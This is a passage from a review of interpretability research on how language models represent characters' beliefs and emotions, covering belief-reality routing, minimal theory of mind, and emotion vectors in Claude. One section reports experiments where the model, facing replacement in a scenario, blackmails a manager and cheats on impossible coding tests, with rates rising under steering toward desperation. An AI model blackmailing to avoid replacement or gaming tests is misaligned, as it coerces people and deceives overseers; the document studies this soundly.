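Within the shared subspace, related kinds of space have similar representations. A probe that Steele and colleagues trained to recognise one kind worked better on related kinds, such as "past" and "yesterday", than on unrelated ones. Beliefs grouped with reported speech but were no further from hypotheticals than unrelated kinds usually are from each other, and the swaps gave the same result. Only the painting subspaces stood out, because they transferred less well than the others. The researchers take this as support for Fauconnier's view, but they had only about two examples of each class, so they could have missed a small difference between beliefs and the rest.

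The texts also didn't test the logical feature that most clearly sets beliefs apart, which is that replacing a name in a belief report with another name for the same thing can make a true report false. The results show that the models use a similar format for beliefs and other non-actual situations, but the models could still treat them differently when drawing conclusions.

This sharing weakens one argument for theory of mind in language models. A painting has no mind, so keeping its colours apart from the real ones doesn't require understanding minds. If the same mechanism keeps Anna's blue cup apart from the red one, finding it is not enough to show that the model understands that she has beliefs.

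Without examples in the prompt, the same three small models cannot reliably work out what a character believes from what the character saw. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that Qwen2.5-3B and Pythia-2.8b rely too much on the most recent colour, while Falcon3-3B is simply unreliable. Models from the same families solve the task at about seven billion parameters. Four worked examples raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this task to 87%, but when a text contained both a false belief and the truth, such examples only taught it a strategy that depended on sentence order. A model can therefore have the means to represent an alternative situation without being able to work out its details from a character's point of view or choose the right answer afterwards.

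Working out what Anna believes from what she saw seems to be the most distinctive part of handling her belief. The slot and router experiments don't explain this step, since they either state the belief outright or start from the colour the model has already inferred.

### What a model reports and what it reasons with

Another experiment in the companion study suggests that reporting something and reasoning from it can involve different directions in the activations. False-belief tests, however, are usually based on the assumption that a model which reports Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket will also use that belief to predict where she looks.

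Steele and colleagues gave the models an object's colour and a sorting rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They then trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it named.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Named person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | reported colour | 100% | 0% |
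| Qwen2.5-3B | named person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | named person | 29% | 100% |

The researchers could change the colour Qwen reported without changing the person it sent the object to. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the person about half the time. Pythia couldn't apply the rule, so it provided no evidence either way. Each result comes from a single training run and one sorting rule, and the texts involved no false beliefs.

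If the same separation exists for beliefs, an edit that changes a model's answer about where Sally thinks the marble is might not change its prediction about where she will look. The direction that Zhu and colleagues derived from belief questions also improved Mistral's answers about actions, though much less than its answers about beliefs, which suggests at least some overlap between what the model uses for the two kinds of question.

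## What it takes to represent a belief as a belief

A model that could report where Sally thinks the marble is, but couldn't use this to predict where she will look, would miss much of what a belief is. Psychologists and philosophers have worked out what else representing a belief involves, mostly in disputes about infants and chimpanzees. Infants and chimpanzees sometimes behave as if they knew what others see or believe, but there may be simpler explanations for this behavior, and similar explanations could apply to language models.

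### What a reader might represent about Noor

Noor, the barista from BigToM, fills a pitcher with oat milk and misses her coworker swapping it for almond milk. A reader can keep track of her at three grades:

- *Access*: Noor saw the oat milk and did not see the swap.
- *Attributed content*: "oat milk" is stored as Noor's, so the reader can retrieve it when a question is about her.
- *Belief as such*: Noor is in a state that can be wrong, that guides her actions together with her desires, and that depends on how she conceives of things.

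Desires matter because the same belief can lead to opposite actions. Noor will pour from the pitcher if a customer orders oat milk, but not if the customer is allergic to oats. Her conception of the pitcher also matters. Her coworker has just refilled it without her knowledge, so she believes that the pitcher contains oat milk, but not that the pitcher her coworker has just refilled contains oat milk. Philosophers call this *referential opacity*: replacing one description of a thing with another description of it can make a true belief report false.

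Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) describes a belief as an attitude to a content, with a certain psychological role. Perceptions cause and justify the belief, it interacts with other beliefs and with desires, and it causes and justifies actions.

The attitude is easy to overlook in a model, because Noor could believe, hope or fear that the pitcher contains oat milk. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, contrast believing that a house is on fire with intending to set it on fire. They consider how AI systems might realise such distinctions to be an important but under-investigated question.

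### Out-of-date beliefs and out-of-date photographs

Josef Perner argued in 1991 that understanding belief requires *metarepresentation*, which means representing a representation as a representation. A child has to grasp that Sally's belief is about the marble and that it represents the marble as being in the basket, whether or not it is there. Perner suggested that younger children instead predict actions from facts. For example, they might expect James to run towards a bus because it is about to leave, without considering whether he knows this. Apperly and Butterfill reply that this account must be incomplete, since infants and some animals can handle cases in which two individuals have seen different things.

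If metarepresentation is a general ability, it should also apply to pictures. Deborah Zaitchik tested this in 1990 by photographing an object, moving it, and asking children where it was in the photograph. Young children found this at least as hard as a false-belief task. But in 1992 Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported that autistic children who failed false-belief tasks usually passed the photograph version, which suggests that representing beliefs poses a separate difficulty.

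Perner answered that the photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows where the object was when the picture was taken, whereas Sally's belief is about where the marble is now. A signpost that still points to a café's old address is a closer comparison because it misrepresents the present, although a signpost has no desires and doesn't use the information it carries.

In tests like the Sally-Anne task, a respondent can answer correctly by recalling where the marble was when Sally left. This strategy fails for a belief that was never true. If a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, nothing implies that the cup was ever blue. A model therefore needs more than a record of the cup's earlier state to answer that Anna thinks it is blue, although the text states her belief explicitly.

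### A cheaper substitute for belief

Apperly and Butterfill think that infants, some animals and adults in a hurry track something simpler than beliefs, which they call *registrations*. A person encounters an object when it is within a certain region around them, which roughly matches what they can perceive. Then:

a person registers an object at a location if they encountered it there and have not since encountered it elsewhere.

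Sally still registers the marble in the basket after Anna moves it, so a registration can be incorrect. If people go where they register an object, Sally will go to the basket. Keeping track of registrations is therefore enough to pass the Sally story.

It may also be enough to explain a 2005 experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon. An actor saw a slice of watermelon go into a green box but did not see it being moved later to a yellow one. Infants aged 15 months looked longer when she then reached into the yellow box, as if this surprised them.

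Registrations take less effort to represent than beliefs because they only relate a person to an object and a place or property. They therefore can't capture the belief that there is no red ball in the cupboard. Each registration also determines where an action will be directed, without the open-ended interaction between beliefs and desires. Butterfill and Apperly (2013) develop the idea further in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, and *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly* (2013) places it between generalising about behaviour and attributing beliefs in full.

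The proposal is testable because a system that uses few cognitive resources should have odd limits. Infants who see up to three objects go into a box search it the right number of times, but after seeing four they tend to search only once, so they evidently use something more limited than counting. Apperly and Butterfill expect similar limits in tracking beliefs.

*Do we use different tools to mindread a defendant and a goalkeeper?* describes an experiment by Jason Low and Joseph Watts with a puppet that is blue on one side and red on the other, which only the participant knows. The puppet goes into the right-hand box and then into the left-hand one. If an agent who wants something blue sees the blue side on the first trip and the red side on the second, he will think there are two puppets and look for the blue one on the right. His registration of the puppet would instead predict a search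 on the left, where he last encountered it.

Low and Watts found in 2013 that even adults did not anticipate the agent's choice with their eye movements, though they could work it out when asked. This is consistent with people having a fast system that tracks registrations and a slower one that reasons about beliefs. But the task also requires participants to imagine what the agent sees from the other side, so their eye movements may have been wrong for a reason unrelated to belief.

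### Rules about behaviour, and effects without mindreading

Daniel Povinelli and colleagues proposed a still simpler explanation, that an animal might learn, or be born with, rules that link one behaviour to another. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested such a rule for infants: "people look for objects where they last set eyes on them". With this rule, an infant could predict where Sally will search from what she did earlier, without representing any of her mental states. But researchers can write a rule of this kind to fit almost any experiment once they have its results.

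One reply is that separate rules require more links than a shared internal variable. Suppose a character can miss an event in five ways, such as being asleep or out of the room, and that this affects four kinds of behaviour. Linking each cue to each behaviour separately would take 5 × 4 = 20 links. If every cue instead sets one variable, and that variable drives every behaviour, only 5 + 4 = 9 are needed. Andrew Whiten called such a variable an intervening variable. In a language model, researchers can look for it directly by checking whether an edit learned from one kind of cue works for another, and whether it changes what the character does as well as what the character would say.

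There is some evidence of this in models. The value slot holds both stated and inferred beliefs, so two kinds of cue lead to the same variable, but the only behaviour tested was naming a colour.

Apperly and Butterfill offer another reply, based on work by Dana Samson and colleagues. Adults counted the objects they could see in a picture that also contained a human figure, or avatar. They were slower when the avatar could see fewer objects than they could, even in a block of 52 trials that never asked about the avatar's view. A rule linking one behaviour to another does not represent what the avatar sees, so it produces nothing that could interfere with the participant's own perspective.

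Cecilia Heyes objected in 2014 that general processes could cause this interference. For instance, the avatar may simply draw attention to one side of the picture. She called such effects *submentalizing*. She, Idalmis Santiesteban and others replaced the avatar with an arrow, which cannot see, and found similar interference.

Researchers next blocked the avatar's view. Tiziano Furlanetto and colleagues reported in 2016 that the interference disappeared when participants knew the avatar's goggles were opaque, but Jane Conway and colleagues found in 2017 that it persisted when the avatar couldn't see.

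For language models, a painting serves much the same purpose as the arrow, and the mechanism that separates beliefs from facts seems to handle paintings too. This supports Heyes's objection to some extent, but it isn't decisive, because a general mechanism could still help to represent beliefs if the rest of the model used its output as a belief.

### "Knows" and "thinks" in a programming language

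Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) make the difference between these abilities precise in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. They propose that a theory of mind is like a small programming language, and that reasoning about a situation is like writing a program in it. Their example is memo, a language for modelling how people reason about each other.

In one program, Zoe wants to meet Ali but isn't sure which bar he will choose. Her own choice follows

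P(Zoe chooses bar b) ∝ exp(10 · P_Zoe(Ali is at b)).

P_Zoe is the probability Zoe assigns to finding Ali there, and 10 is the value she places on meeting him. If she wanted to avoid him, the 10 would become −10 and the same belief would keep her away. The Memo language enforces part of the role that beliefs play, because it does not run a program in which Zoe is uncertain where Ali is but chooses according to where he actually is.

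Memo has two ways to describe what someone has in mind. "Knows" points to a variable that already exists, while "thinks" opens a new set of statements with variables of its own. Chandra and colleagues also consider a reduced language, memo-junior, which has "knows" but lacks "thinks" and a related statement for learning from observations. They compare the two on the unexpected-contents task, here with a pencil in a sweet box and a friend who hasn't looked inside. In simplified form:

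| Statement about the friend | What it refers to | Predicted guess |
|---|---|---|
| knows(box.contents) | the real contents, a pencil | pencil |
| thinks[box.contents′ = sweets] | a separate variable, marked ′ | sweets |

With "knows" alone, the friend can be informed or uninformed but never mistaken. Three-year-olds typically give the answer in the first row. They also understand some desires before they understand false beliefs. For example, children who preferred crackers gave broccoli to an adult who had shown she liked broccoli and disliked crackers. Memo-junior can model this too, because its statement for desires finds possible outcomes by looking ahead in the program and doesn't need a separate version of the world.

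The comparison with three-year-olds assumes that they fail because they cannot represent false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues stipulate this, but the infant experiments cast doubt on it. The formal difference doesn't depend on that assumption and can be used to classify the evidence from models. No character in Prakash and colleagues' restaurant stories has a false belief, so a system limited to "knows" could solve all of them. It could even pass the Sally story if it stored the marble's old location as a separate fact and had Sally act on that fact. But it couldn't represent Anna's belief that a cup is blue if the cup was never blue.

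### Lois Lane and the two names

Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, because she doesn't know they are the same man. A system that records only which man a belief is about, and not how she identifies him, has to attribute both beliefs to her or neither. A memo program could in principle use "thinks" to represent Lois's view of the world as containing two people where there is really one. Chandra and colleagues mention that memo handles referential opacity, but they don't work through a case like this.

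A language model could correctly answer that Lois Lane doesn't believe Clark Kent can fly without representing her belief. It might associate "can fly" with "Superman" and never connect the two names. A fair test would therefore also ask whether Clark Kent can really fly, and whether his mother, who knows his secret, believes he can. It would also need invented characters, because Superman appears often in the training text.

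If a model represents beliefs as beliefs, editing its representation of what Lois believes about Superman should leave its representation of her belief about Clark unchanged. Editing its representation of whether the man can actually fly should change its answer about reality whether the question calls him Superman or Clark. Steele, Wen and Han's colour experiments used only one name for each object, so they can't show whether the beliefs a model attributes to characters behave this way.

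### What Anna thinks Ben thinks

People also have beliefs about beliefs. Because "thinks" in memo can contain any statement, including another "thinks", programmers can nest beliefs to any depth. The appendices of *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* describe a test of how language models handle one step of this nesting. Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete a sentence about what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks it is.

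Without examples, base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually by giving the real colour. Chat training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 9% to 94%, where choosing at random between the two colours would give 50%. The chat version also scored 97% on a version of the task about a moved object. Llama-3.1-8B's chat version generalised less well, scoring 88% on the colours but 57% to 65% on the moved object, where its answers mostly depended on the order in which the text mentioned the locations.

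The base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B could do the task they had failed when the prompt led them through two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. With this prompt, the 7B model scored 99% and the 14B model scored 100%. With four worked examples that didn't include the steps, the 7B model scored 11%.

Steele, Wen and Han then examined internal representations in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. A subspace trained on simple beliefs had 90% of its usual effect on answers about nested beliefs, and a subspace trained on nested beliefs had its full effect on answers about simple ones. They conclude that nested beliefs reuse the value slot. But in these texts, Anna is right about what colour Ben thinks it is, so a model could ignore Anna and still answer correctly. If it did, the two subspaces would match because the model was treating nested beliefs as simple ones.

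A further experiment avoids this problem by using stories about deception with three different colours, so that the nested belief differs from both the simple belief and reality. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had its own router, which had no effect on questions about simple beliefs. This is better evidence that the model distinguishes the two levels, though it comes from one model and the researchers call the appendix results preliminary.

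In memo, the same "thinks" works at every depth, so a separate router for each level isn't quite what its design would suggest. A model could instead learn one selector for "what Ben thinks" and another for "what Anna thinks Ben thinks", much as someone might memorise two phrases without learning the grammar that generates them. Researchers could test for a general mechanism by checking whether the parts that handle one and two levels also handle a third without further training. The companion study also found separate routers for a painting of a photograph, so this kind of nesting isn't specific to minds.

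### The grade each result reaches

The grades don't form a simple ladder, because a result can show one feature of belief and leave out another that seems more basic.

| Result | Grade it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping whether a BigToM character saw the change | Access | Where the model stores the inferred belief |
| Lookbacks in the restaurant stories | Attributed content, linked to a particular character | False beliefs |
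| Routers for belief and reality | Attributed content that can be false | Whose belief it is, since each story has one believer |
| Steering predictions of actions | Attributed content with some link to action | Whether the belief combines with desires |
| Router for nested belief | Attributed content at a second level | Whether the nesting can go deeper |

None of these results shows that a model represents a belief as a belief. Zhu and colleagues come closest to showing the link to action, because the effect of their steering carried over from beliefs to actions. But each BigToM story gives the character only one desire, so the model did not have to combine that desire with the belief.

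Varying what Noor wants would show whether a model combines the two:

| Noor believes the pitcher holds | She wants | She will |
|---|---|---|
| oat milk | oat milk | pour from it |
| oat milk | almond milk | look elsewhere |
| almond milk | oat milk | look elsewhere |
| almond milk | almond milk | pour from it |

Suppose researchers replace the part of an activation that represents Noor's belief that the pitcher holds oat milk with one that represents almond milk. Noor should then stop pouring in the stories where she wants oat milk and start pouring in those where she wants almond milk. An edit that only makes "pour" more or less likely can't do both. If one swap produced both changes, and also changed what Noor would say is in the pitcher, it would be strong evidence that the model represents a state with the role of a belief. Showing that the state also depends on how Noor conceives of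 the pitcher would require a test like the one for Lois Lane.

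## Characters' emotions and the assistant's own

When a chatbot answers a user, it writes the words of a character, the AI assistant. The model might use the same representations for the assistant's mental states as for Noor's or Sally's, and these representations might affect what the assistant does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They extracted directions for emotions from stories about characters. Adding these directions to the model's activations changed the assistant's choices.

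### Getting a vector from stories

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. This gave 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion indirectly. In one story about desperation, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his belongings to a pawn shop and chews his cheek until it bleeds.

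The researchers then ran the model on these stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion e, they calculated

v_e = (average activation in stories about e) − (average activation across all 171 emotions).

To remove features unrelated to emotion, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those activations, and removed these directions from every v_e. The result is an emotion vector, which is active at a token to the extent that the token's activation points in the vector's direction.

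In one check, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changed between messages. Raising the dose to a dangerous level made the "afraid" vector more active just before the reply, so the vector responds to more than frightening vocabulary.

The vectors also form a pattern familiar from psychology. They differ most along a direction that corresponds to *valence*, or how pleasant an emotion is, and next most along one that corresponds to *arousal*, or how intense it is. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the meanings of the emotion words alone might produce a similar pattern.

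### Whose emotion is active

The researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. For example, a text might say that a woman is terrified but her friend is calm, then use "her" to refer to the friend. At a word that refers back to one of the people, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and became active in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak.

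The model therefore seems to retrieve the emotion of whoever the text mentions. It might do this through a lookback, as Llama-3-70B does to find Carla's drink, but the researchers only measured activity here and didn't swap activations to test this.

The researchers also tested whether the model separates the user's emotion from the assistant's. They wrote eight user messages to which the assistant should respond with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The researchers measured the activity of the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The values at these two points had a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" vector was more active at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's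 emotion.

A low correlation could also arise because a full stop and a colon are different kinds of token. But when the model continued each conversation for 20 tokens, the values at the colon predicted the average emotional activity in the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than the values at the user's full stop did (0.59). So the model seems to determine the emotional tone of a reply before writing it, although eight messages are a small sample.

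### No special place for the assistant

These results leave open whether the model represents the assistant's emotions differently from other characters' emotions. To find out, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker a random emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then extracted vectors for each speaker's emotion, both from that speaker's own turns and from the other speaker's.

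| Where they measured | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human's turns | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's turns | other speaker | present speaker |

The two kinds of present-speaker vector were very similar, and so were the two kinds of other-speaker vector. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. The vectors work somewhat like the words "I" and "you", whose referents depend on who is speaking. The philosophical paper *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls such representations "relationally indexed".

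Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names or presenting the dialogue as a story hardly changed the vectors. The researchers thus found no special representation of the assistant's emotions, though their method may have missed one. The original story vectors were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones, which may be partly because some of the stories had first-person narrators.

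The two kinds of vector also had different effects when the researchers used them to steer the model's reply to the greeting "Hi, Claude." The present-speaker vector for "afraid" produced a plea for help, while the other-speaker vector produced an assurance that the user was safe. Likewise, the other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology, and the present-speaker vectors closest to that vector were those for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". Several other replies were garbled, so the steering was probably rather strong. Still, the model can evidently represent a user's fear in a form that leads it to reassure them rather than sound afraid.

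Even if a model has no special format for the assistant's emotions, it may mark in some other way that the assistant is speaking. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, when it answered as the ordinary assistant, played a role such as a janitor or a dog, or wrote a story. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands.

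Adding some of these features made the model behave more like a typical assistant. For example, a persona kept asking whether it could help. In the middle and late layers, these features were active for the assistant and less so for the personas, but they played no part when the model wrote stories. Only seven features passed the researchers' filters, five in the middle layer and two in the late one. If Claude has similar features, they could indicate that the assistant is speaking, while the emotion vectors indicate its mood. Neither study tested whether a model combines these two kinds of information.

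### Effects on the assistant's choices

The emotion vectors come from stories about characters, so they might have no effect on what the assistant prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 64 activities that ranged from appealing to repugnant. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, they asked the model which activity it would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for option (A), like the one that distorted DeepSeek's results, should largely cancel out.

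The researchers used the answers to calculate Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against each other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active on the words for them (r = 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (r = −0.74).

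The researchers then divided the activities in half and added an emotion vector to the words for one half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time against a rival, it would now choose that activity about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely followed that vector's earlier correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

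Directions learned from characters' emotions can therefore change what the assistant chooses. But the researchers added them only to the words for the activity, so they may have made the activity seem blissful without putting the assistant in a blissful state. When they steered the same words at a lower strength and asked the model to describe the activity, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity".

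Two further experiments are less open to this objection, because the researchers steered the model throughout a task. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the manager in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released one recognised too often that this was a test. In one version of the scenario, steering with a strength of 5% of the typical size of an activation had these effects:

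| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The second experiment used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs under strong steering away from "desperate" and in about 70% under equally strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

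Steering with "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, so it probably didn't merely disrupt the model. Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the blackmail either, since both "happy" and "sad" made it less frequent. In an unsteered run that ended in blackmail, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep his affair private, and again when it reasoned about Alex's approaching deadline. The model seems to use the same representation for a character in the emails and for the assistant.

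This is good evidence that steering with these vectors can change the assistant's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model uses them on unaltered text. Steering away from "desperate" ended the blackmail, which suggests that something along this direction normally contributes to it. But this edit, too, may have pushed activations outside their normal range. The vectors' correlation with preferences was also much the same at every depth, whereas steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Much of what researchers can read from the other layers may therefore not affect the model's choices.

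Sofroniew and colleagues describe the model as having *functional emotions*, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that abstract representations of emotion concepts cause this. They stress that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

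Adding an emotion vector can lead the model to attribute that emotion to someone else but not to itself. With the "angry" vector added, it completed "He feels" with a description of clenched fists and rage, but it completed "I feel" with a statement that it seemed to be functioning properly and didn't know whether it had feelings.

### The search for a lasting emotion

The emotion vectors mainly reflect the emotion that matters for the current or next few words, so they change much faster than a person's mood. Someone who has just received terrible news, for example, usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Anthropic explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends.

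Emotion representations partly persist from earlier text. In one test, a user described a marriage as going either well or badly, then announced an anniversary party in the same words in both cases. In the late layers, the "happy" vector was somewhat more active during the announcement when the marriage was going well, and much more active just before the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stays active throughout the speaker's words, even when those words are unrelated to the emotion. They generated dialogues that began with a description of how one speaker felt, then trained a linear probe to identify that emotion from the speaker's turns. Guessing among the 15 emotions would give about 7% accuracy.

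| What the speaker does | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Despite these results, the probe failed on ordinary documents. It responded very weakly to them, and the passages it responded to most strongly had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. The lowest score fits this explanation because it came from the only case where the speaker's words were taken from existing neutral dialogues. In the other cases, a model was given the speaker's intended emotion and wrote the words, which could therefore have contained clues to it.

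The researchers also extracted vectors from dialogues in which a speaker conceals an emotion. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion but stays calm in front of a colleague. These vectors responded to denials, such as "I am not angry" from someone with good reason to be angry. The researchers then steered the model as it wrote the words of David, who owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. When they used the vector for concealed fear, David declared that he wasn't afraid of anything. The vectors seem to represent the act of concealing an emotion rather than the emotion itself. Steering with them also had little effect on blackmail, though we might expect hidden anger to increase it.

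The failed search doesn't rule out a lasting state. A linear probe could miss one that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The model could also retrieve the emotion from earlier words when needed, through a lookback. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that constant activity may therefore be the wrong thing to require of a language model. But a model can retrieve a fictional character's emotion in the same way, so this ability doesn't distinguish an emotion of the assistant's own from one the model attributes to a character.

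Chat training did have a lasting effect on emotion vectors just before the assistant's replies. It made some, such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", more active, and others, such as "playful" and "enthusiastic", less active. The change was similar for neutral and emotionally charged messages (r = 0.90). It resembles a temperament more than an emotion, because it doesn't depend on what has just happened.

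### Replications on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated parts of the study on other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used Gemma 2 27B without chat training. He had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and followed the original procedure as closely as he could. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. He doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the arousal result held only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions.

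A base model has never learned to play an assistant, so learning to predict text must be enough to produce this structure. Part of the structure doesn't require the model to interpret the stories, since Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 for valence in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The arrangement of the vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model represents characters' emotions as such. The Tylenol messages are better evidence because they required the model to interpret the dose.

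Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model was given stories written by both models, nine per emotion from each. At the best layer, the correlation for valence was between 0.72 and 0.83. For arousal, it was 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 with Apertus's. The choice of stories can thus change the vectors considerably.

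Neither replication included steering, so they don't test whether characters' emotions affect an assistant's preferences or its willingness to blackmail someone.

### Emotions, situations or concepts

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions, because the method can't distinguish the two when they occur together. For example, characters in stories about desperation tend to be running out of money, time or options. The "desperate" vector might therefore represent having few options left, and a model that represents its situation this way could turn to blackmail without anything like an emotion.

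The study's design partly guards against this. The model wrote stories about every topic with every emotion, so some tenants with eviction notices are calm and others are desperate. The researchers also steered the model while asking it what had just happened, and it didn't report events like those in the stories. But the stories about desperate tenants may describe a worse predicament, and the steering test would not detect something as general as a lack of options. Stories that describe the same predicament and differ only in how the character reacts would separate the two explanations better.

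In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross accept that the vectors stand for emotion concepts but deny that this amounts to functional emotion. They argue that emotions have two main functions: helping to interpret a situation and reorganising how someone deals with it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Goldenberg and Gross see some evidence for the first function in Claude but say that its vectors only influence the output, like any other information in the text.

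They also point out that brain activity during the same emotion varies greatly between people and occasions, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. But averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector even if the activations differed greatly between stories, so the vector doesn't show that the model's states are more uniform than ours.

Goldenberg and Gross are right that a model performs the same sequence of calculations for every token, but its attention might still narrow, because attention depends on the activations, including the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure whether it does. Researchers could add the "afraid" vector and check whether attention heads concentrate on threatening words and keep doing so for a while after the threat has passed. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body or conscious feeling,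 and say they would accept that a language model has emotions if such representations reorganised its processing in a broad and sustained way.

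## What would count as the model's own belief

Emotion vectors can change what the assistant does, but this doesn't settle whether it has emotions. Whether the model has beliefs of its own is a similarly open question, and it is easy to miss because of how researchers have labelled their data. Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle label, which marks whether a statement is true in the story, as the model's "own belief status". They also attribute wrong answers about Noor to the model's failure to recognise that her beliefs may differ from its own. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the models seem to represent a distinction between self and other, with the model as the all-knowing reader.

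The oracle label depends only on the text. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" would be true in Noor's story even if no model had ever read it. Both interpretations, however, assume that the model believes whatever is true in the story.

### When a story contradicts the facts

Readers of a novel keep track of what is true in the story without believing it. Suppose that in one novel, France moves its capital from Paris to Lyon and later to Marseille. Anna, a sailor, has heard about the first move but not the second.

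| The capital of France is | Anna believes it | True in the novel | An informed reader believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | no | no | yes |
| Lyon | yes | no | no |
| Marseille | no | yes | no |

The oracle label matches the third column, but a model's own beliefs about France, if it has any, should match the last column. In Noor's story the last column would be empty, because there is no real pitcher to have beliefs about. At most, a reader believes that *in the story* the pitcher contains almond milk, and perhaps Zhu and colleagues only mean that the model believes this. Even so, being able to read out the label doesn't show that the model has this belief. The reality router doesn't show that the model has a belief either, since it selects the colour that the text presents as real.

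Researchers could separate the two by training one probe on the oracle labels of ordinary stories and another on facts such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", then applying both to the novel. A probe that tracks the story will classify the statement about Marseille as true, while one that tracks what the model learned in training will classify the statement about Paris as true. If both probes classified the Marseille statement as true, the model's representation of truth would seem to adapt to the text it is given.

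Editing the activations would be a stronger test. After the novel, the researchers could ask the model where the government sits in the story and which city a tourist should visit to see the French parliament. Editing the representation of what is true in the story should change only the first answer, while editing the representation of what the model itself holds true should change only the second.

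The same paragraph describing Marseille as France's capital could appear in a novel or in a news agency report published after the model's training ended. It describes the same situation in both cases, but a reader who trusts the agency would change their mind about the real capital only after reading the report. A representation of the model's own belief should therefore depend on the source, unlike a representation of what is true according to the text.

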